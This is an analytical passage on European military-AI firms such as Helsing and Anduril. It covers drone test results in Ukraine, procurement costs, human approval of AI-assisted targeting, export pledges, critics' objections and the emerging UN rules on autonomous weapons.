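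In January 2026, Bloomberg described an internal German presentation about tests of Helsing's HX-2 drone in Ukraine. Bloomberg reported that only a quarter of the drones took off in one trial and that Ukraine was holding off on new orders. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the report, jamming had repeatedly cut the link to the operators, and some of the promised AI functions were missing. Helsing (2026) replied the same day that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2 and that the drone had hit at or close to 100% of its targets in army tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. A German defence ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation, according to Kyiv Post.

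Shortly afterwards, Politico and Die Welt reported that the HX-2 had reached its target in five of 14 deployments in Ukraine, or 36% (*Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine*, ECCI, 2026, a reprint of the Politico story). According to the German ministry's data, most of the failures came from technical problems such as unstable video, not from Russian countermeasures. Helsing replied that the numbers were too small for any reliable conclusion.

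Fourteen flights are too few to distinguish a drone that hits 20% of the time from one that hits 60%, but they are enough to show that the HX-2 performed far below its training-ground results. If its true hit rate under those conditions were 90%, a series this bad would happen about once in a million times.

The drone has probably improved since. In March 2026 a DW reporter accompanied an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. According to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), the motor failed to start on the first attempt. The drone took off on the second, but then the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew gave up. One would expect clouds to hinder a drone that navigates by camera, although DW did not establish the cause. On its next mission the crew hit a truck and credited the better weather. The unit's senior sergeant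 wanted to keep using the HX-2. He said Helsing's older HF-1 had also started badly and now hit more than half of its targets in that sector.

Soldiers of another brigade gave a higher figure, about 80% hits, in a UNITED24 Media film, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. This is weaker evidence than the 14 recorded deployments, because soldiers in a state-owned outlet's film are unlikely to complain about a weapon that Germany pays for. Helsing did not answer when DW asked in April for the current hit rate.

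None of this applies directly to the drones Germany is buying, because the Bundeswehr has had both models modified. No army has yet used the modified versions in combat.

### What the drones cost

In April 2025, Bloomberg reported complaints from former employees, investors and military experts that Helsing's drones were overpriced and its software was faulty. In July, Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025) reported that Ukraine called the cost "very economical" and that Helsing took no profit on its deliveries there. The two accounts are compatible, because a company that forgoes profit can still be expensive if its own costs are high.

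The German contracts allow a rough comparison. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives the numbers of HX-2 and Virtus drones, and Janes gives the FV-014's range and warhead.

| | HX-2 (Helsing) | Virtus (Stark) | FV-014 (Rheinmetall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | up to 100 km | over 130 km | up to 100 km |
| Warhead | up to 5 kg | 5 kg | 4 kg |
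| First order | €268m | €268m | about €298m |
| Drones in first order | 4,300 | 2,200 | about 2,500 |
| Order value per drone | €62,000 | €122,000 | €119,000 |

The figures in the last row are only a rough guide to price, because Helsing's order also includes warheads, ground stations, software and training equipment, and the other two orders may include more or less of these. Even so, the HX-2 looks much cheaper than the other two.

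The cost per hit matters more to an army than the cost per drone. On these figures, the HX-2 is cheaper per hit as long as it hits more than about half as often as Virtus. If both hit 90% of the time, a hit costs about €69,000 with the HX-2 and €135,000 with Virtus. At the 36% hit rate from Ukraine, the HX-2's cost per hit would rise to about €173,000. It would be unfair to compare Helsing's combat results with Stark's trial results, but the calculation shows how much Helsing's price advantage depends on reliability.

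Some drones are much cheaper than Helsing's HX-2. Auterion, which replaced Helsing as Rheinmetall's partner, sells software and small onboard computers that other manufacturers build into their drones. In 2025 it agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 such kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each without the drone. Germany is also reportedly financing 50,000 small attack drones from Auterion for Ukraine, more than eleven times the number of HX-2s in the Bundeswehr's first order. Small drones usually carry less and reach perhaps 20 kilometres, so they cannot replace an HX-2 against a supply depot far behind the front. But an army could send a dozen against a truck near the front line and still spend less than it would on one HX-2.

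Some of these companies will probably fail. Helsing's co-chief executive Torsten Reil said in October 2025 that 80% of Europe's defence startups "probably won't make it", according to Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025). He has an interest in saying so, because investors who believe him will prefer the largest company.

### The closed plant in Plymouth

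Despite its size, Helsing lost a British competition for underwater systems. Its SG-1 Fathom is a two-metre underwater drone that glides without a propeller for up to 90 days and listens for ships and submarines. Helsing's Lura software classifies the sounds. The company set up a Fathom factory in Plymouth under a defence agreement between Germany and Britain, and hoped to supply Atlantic Net, the Royal Navy's underwater sensor system.

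The Navy chose Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company based in the United States, and Helsing closed the plant. European sovereignty was a weaker argument in Britain than in Germany because both bidders were foreign to Britain. Helsing still has the Fathom and the Australian underwater firm it bought in 2025, but it needs an order from another navy.

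## What do these companies change in the military use of AI?

"Militarisation of AI" can mean that investors and engineers are moving into weapons, that makers of general-purpose AI are working with arms companies, or that software is taking over steps in the use of force. Helsing and Anduril are involved in all three, but the evidence is much stronger for the first than for the other two.

### Money and engineers

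Venture investors put $1.6 billion into military, national-security and law-enforcement startups in 2020, $9.6 billion in 2025 and more than $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026. These figures come from the data company Crunchbase, as reported in Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026). Anduril's $5 billion round makes up a third of the 2026 sum, but even without it, funding in those five months matches the total for all of 2025. Helsing, Quantum Systems and Stark raised roughly $3.5 billion more in June and July.

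Venture capital is still small next to defence budgets. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. But venture capital has more influence than its share suggests, because it pays for weapons that no ministry has yet ordered.

The movement of engineers into defence is harder to measure. Helsing had about 900 employees in 2025, and its chief scientist, Antoine Bordes, previously helped run Meta's AI research laboratory. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives reserve officers, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir and the chief product officer of OpenAI.

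### General-purpose AI firms

OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its rules in January 2024, and a year later Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Helsing and Anduril have both partnered with such firms, but the partnerships have produced few public results so far.

Helsing and the French company Mistral announced a partnership in February 2025. They want to develop vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into actions. An operator might tell a drone in plain words to search the trees north of a road, and the model would plan the flight. More than a year later, Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) described these aims but no product, test result or customer.

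OpenAI and Anduril announced in December 2024 that they would use OpenAI's models to help detect and assess attacking drones. Neither company appears to have published results since. The clearest case of a general-purpose model in military targeting is Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir's Maven reportedly ran when the United States attacked Iran in February 2026.

### One attack from detection to impact

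Suppose a Russian supply truck is parked beside a village 60 kilometres behind the front, and a brigade has Altra and some HX-2 drones. Helsing and trade journalists who have seen the system say the work divides roughly as follows.

| Step | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Search | marks possible vehicles in the drone video | chooses the area |
| Identification | classifies the truck and fixes its position | checks the picture |
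| Choice of weapon | proposes an HX-2 | accepts or picks something else |
| Approval | nothing | designates the target |
| Flight | navigates and coordinates several drones | can take control while the radio link holds |
| Final dive | tracks the truck and steers into it | can intervene only if the link still holds |

Anduril describes a similar division of tasks for its small loitering munition Bolt-M. The operator decides where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike, and the drone can finish the attack if it then loses its link to the operator.

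In both systems a person decides whether to attack, but relies on what the software has found, labelled and suggested. This is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each attack. With a "human on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it.

Published descriptions of the HX-2 differ on how much control a human operator has over its attacks. Calibre Defence reports that the drone can recognise targets by itself, and that Helsing could technically let it decide to attack too but leaves that decision to humans for ethical reasons. *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026) also reports that company representatives stressed human-in-the-loop control. Yet according to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, Helsing sees the HX-2 as a weapon with an operator on the loop. In December 2024, Janes concluded from company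 information that a drone cut off from its operator could still search for, identify and engage targets.

These accounts may be consistent if "on the loop" refers to the flight after a person has approved the target, or if the drone has several modes and each army chooses which to use. The second reading fits a later report by Janes, in which the person presenting the drone said Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. In either case, software settings and orders limit the drone's autonomy, and the hardware would work without that limit.

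An army at war, especially one that is losing, also has a reason to loosen that limit. An HX-2 that loses its link before approval is usually wasted, so the approval rule prevents the most hits where jamming is worst.

Air combat puts similar pressure on pilots. In a statement published by Airbus (2024), Scherf said that there would always be a human in the loop, but that the most dangerous parts of an uncrewed mission would need "a high degree of autonomy". According to Ukrinform, the pilot in the 2025 Gripen trials did not intervene after switching Centaur on, and the AI made the decisions on manoeuvring and engagement. Nobody fired a missile in those trials, so they did not test who would have made the final decision to fire.

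### CONTRA

In October 2026, Helsing presented CONTRA, an air-defence system against drones and cruise missiles. It combines data from radar, cameras and microphones into one picture of the sky, and Altra assigns interceptors that launch from containers. The jet-powered AD-1 Inferno flies at more than 700 km/h, and the rocket-powered AD-2 Ambush is meant to reach twice the speed of sound. *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia’s fast-flying Geran drones* (Sprenger, 2026) gives a price of under $100,000 per shot. According to *CONTRA* (Linnemann, 2026), an interceptor that misses can turn round and try again.

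Such a system leaves very little time for approval. Suppose a jet-powered drone approaches at 600 km/h and the radar detects it 30 kilometres from the container. The drone will be 10 kilometres away in two minutes. An Inferno needs 51 seconds to meet it there, even if it starts at full speed, so the crew has 69 seconds to decide. One operator can make that decision for one drone, but would have only 0.7 seconds for each if a hundred arrived together.

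For large attacks, an army must employ many operators to approve targets individually, let one person approve whole groups of targets, or let the system fire unless somebody stops it. Helsing has not made clear which it intends. Safronov (2026), in *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System*, writes that CONTRA "autonomously decides on target interception while maintaining human oversight", which could describe either of the last two. Airbus (2026) is more open about its interceptor drone, Bird of Prey, which attacks once the operator gives permission or, in some set-ups, unless the operator intervenes.

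CONTRA should also keep working when communications fail. If the operator supervises it over the same connections, it must then either stop firing or fire unsupervised, and Helsing does not appear to have said which. Safronov reports that Helsing has already signed a contract to supply the system, though the interceptors are still being tested.

Automatic air defence is much older than Helsing. Warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, since 1980. Shooting down a drone kills nobody on board, but the danger is that the system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Helsing suggests placing containers along a whole border, where there would be far more friendly and civilian aircraft to mistake for targets than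 around a ship at sea.

CONTRA can also control the HX-2, which attacks targets on the ground. Letting the system fire without approval would be much harder to defend when the target is a truck in a village than when it is a drone over a border. Buyers would need to know that the software does not apply a rule meant for airborne targets to targets on the ground.

Anduril faces the same question on a larger scale. In March 2026 the US Army gave it a contract worth up to $20 billion over ten years to use Lattice against drones. Tech Times reports that Anduril describes Lattice as working faster than human decision-making. American policy allows this. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean that a person decides when to switch a system on but doesn't approve each shot.

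### The companies' case and the democracies-only pledge

Helsing describes its purpose as supplying democracies "so that they can deter and protect". The argument is that Russia can build cheap attack drones by the thousand and is less likely to attack a Europe that can do the same and knows where to aim them. Scherf told Resilience Media that targeting is "the absolute core domain in modern defence" and that Europe must be able to do it independently. On this view, Russia and China would develop the same weapons even if democracies held back.

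This argument is strong for Ukraine, which Russia has already invaded. As a claim about deterrence, it is harder to test, because success means a war that does not happen, and it depends on weapons working better than the HX-2 did in its early months in Ukraine. The argument about falling behind is a good reason to build drones in large numbers, but a country can do that and still require a person to approve each target.

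Helsing pledges to sell only to democratic governments, which rules out at least some business that Anduril, its main competitor, accepts. Anduril has no such rule, and in November 2025 it formed a joint venture with EDGE, a state-owned arms group from the United Arab Emirates, an autocratic monarchy.

Someone has to decide what counts as a democracy, and Helsing does not appear to publish a list of permitted countries or a test for them. In its 2025 ratings, the American organisation Freedom House classed Ukraine as only "partly free". A rule that admitted only "free" countries would therefore exclude Ukraine, which is one of Helsing's main customers and cannot hold elections under martial law. Admitting "partly free" countries would also let in Singapore, where one party has governed since independence. Most people would want to treat Ukraine and Singapore differently, but that requires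 a judgement, which for now Helsing makes.

Outsiders can only partly check Helsing's pledge to sell only to democracies. Exports of weapons of war from Germany need a government licence, and the government's export reports would eventually reveal a sale to a country such as Saudi Arabia. The licence requirement would not necessarily stop that sale, since Germany has approved arms exports to Saudi Arabia and Egypt. It also does little if a buyer stops being a democracy after delivery. Helsing could then withhold software updates, which gives it more leverage than a rifle seller has, but the buyer could still fly the drones it already had. A future owner could also drop the pledge, unless Helsing has written it into its statutes or contracts.

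### What the critics object to

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* that venture capital changes military norms as well as equipment. Venture funds expect many of their companies to fail and need the survivors to grow very fast. Defence startups therefore press governments to buy early and in bulk, and slow testing or restraint starts to look like an obstacle. Anduril, valued at dozens of times its revenue, fits this account well.

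Governments still decide what to buy. The Bundestag cut Helsing's and Stark's framework contracts, so parliament can resist investors' pressure for growth, but the ministry's deadline in Lithuania adds pressure in the same direction.

Secrecy makes this control harder. The public learned of the HX-2's problems in Ukraine from leaked documents, not from Helsing or the ministry. Companies argue that openness would help Russian jammers and saboteurs. That is a good reason to hide radio frequencies and factory addresses, but a poor reason to hide whether a person approves each shot.

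Critics also fear that faster systems could escalate a conflict before leaders understand it. The American security analyst Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the sudden stock-market crashes that trading programs have caused. In a RAND Corporation war game published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A war game can show how this could happen, but not how likely it is. Good automatic defences might instead calm a crisis, because a government that trusts them has less reason to strike first.

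The objection most relevant to Altra and Clarity is that human approval becomes a formality. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target that a system called Lavender proposed in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that the system chose targets and said analysts had to examine each one independently. Even LASR, a British government-backed laboratory for AI security, calls the human in the loop a "sticking plaster". Puscas (2022), of the UN's disarmament research institute, studied the interfaces of such weapons because operators can hardly question information that is missing from their screens.

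According to Stanciuc, an operator using Helsing's Clarity reviews the evidence and authorises every hand-off to a weapon, and the system records each decision with the operator's name. The record would help an investigation afterwards but does less to prevent a mistake, and Linnemann points out that it leaves open how much blame the operator would bear. An army could learn more about whether the review works by secretly mixing false targets into exercises and counting how many its operators reject. If they approve nearly all of them, the review is catching few mistakes.

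Some critics targeted Helsing's funding. Musicians called for a boycott of Spotify when Daniel Ek first invested in Helsing in 2021, and again in 2025, when his firm led a €600 million round. Deerhoof and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard removed their music from the service, and Massive Attack asked its label to do the same. They objected that streaming had made Ek rich enough to finance weapons. Spotify replied that the two companies are separate, which is true, though Ek's fortune connects them. Helsing said Ukraine was the only war zone where its technology was in use. The boycott had no visible effect on Helsing's finances, and a year later the company raised more than twice as much as in the 2025 round.

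### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, an American strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Palantir's Maven system helped the American military attack more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The Financial Times reported that Maven was linked to the targeting process behind the school strike, and Palantir answered that human error, not AI, was responsible (both cited in Stenlund, 2026, *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem*).

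Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US officials cited in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir's answer does not really contradict them, because relying too much on software is also a human error. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

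The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target, how long anyone reviewed it or how old the data was. The pace alone does not show whether people checked the targets. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, which seven people could finish in 24 hours. Headquarters had enough staff to do this, but it is not known whether they did.

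If old data caused the strike, Clarity's rule that independent sources must agree might not have prevented it, because the sources can all be out of date. The rule would also need to limit the age of the evidence or require a new check of the site before the weapon is released.

### The rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company makes them. Altra, Clarity and CONTRA are therefore exempt when used on the battlefield, but Altra would come under the Act if a police force bought it for ordinary police work. The Act covers Mistral's general models because civilians use them too.

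The laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians, also apply to AI weapons, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its members, including Germany, to check whether new weapons can comply. But governments do these reviews themselves and rarely publish them.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations, wants a binding treaty. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Because the conference works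 by consensus, either country can block a treaty there.

Much will depend on the definition. Earlier drafts covered weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. That definition could include CONTRA if it fires without approval, though governments may well want an exception for defence against missiles and drones. It would probably not include Maven or Clarity, because a person approves each target, even if the review is brief.
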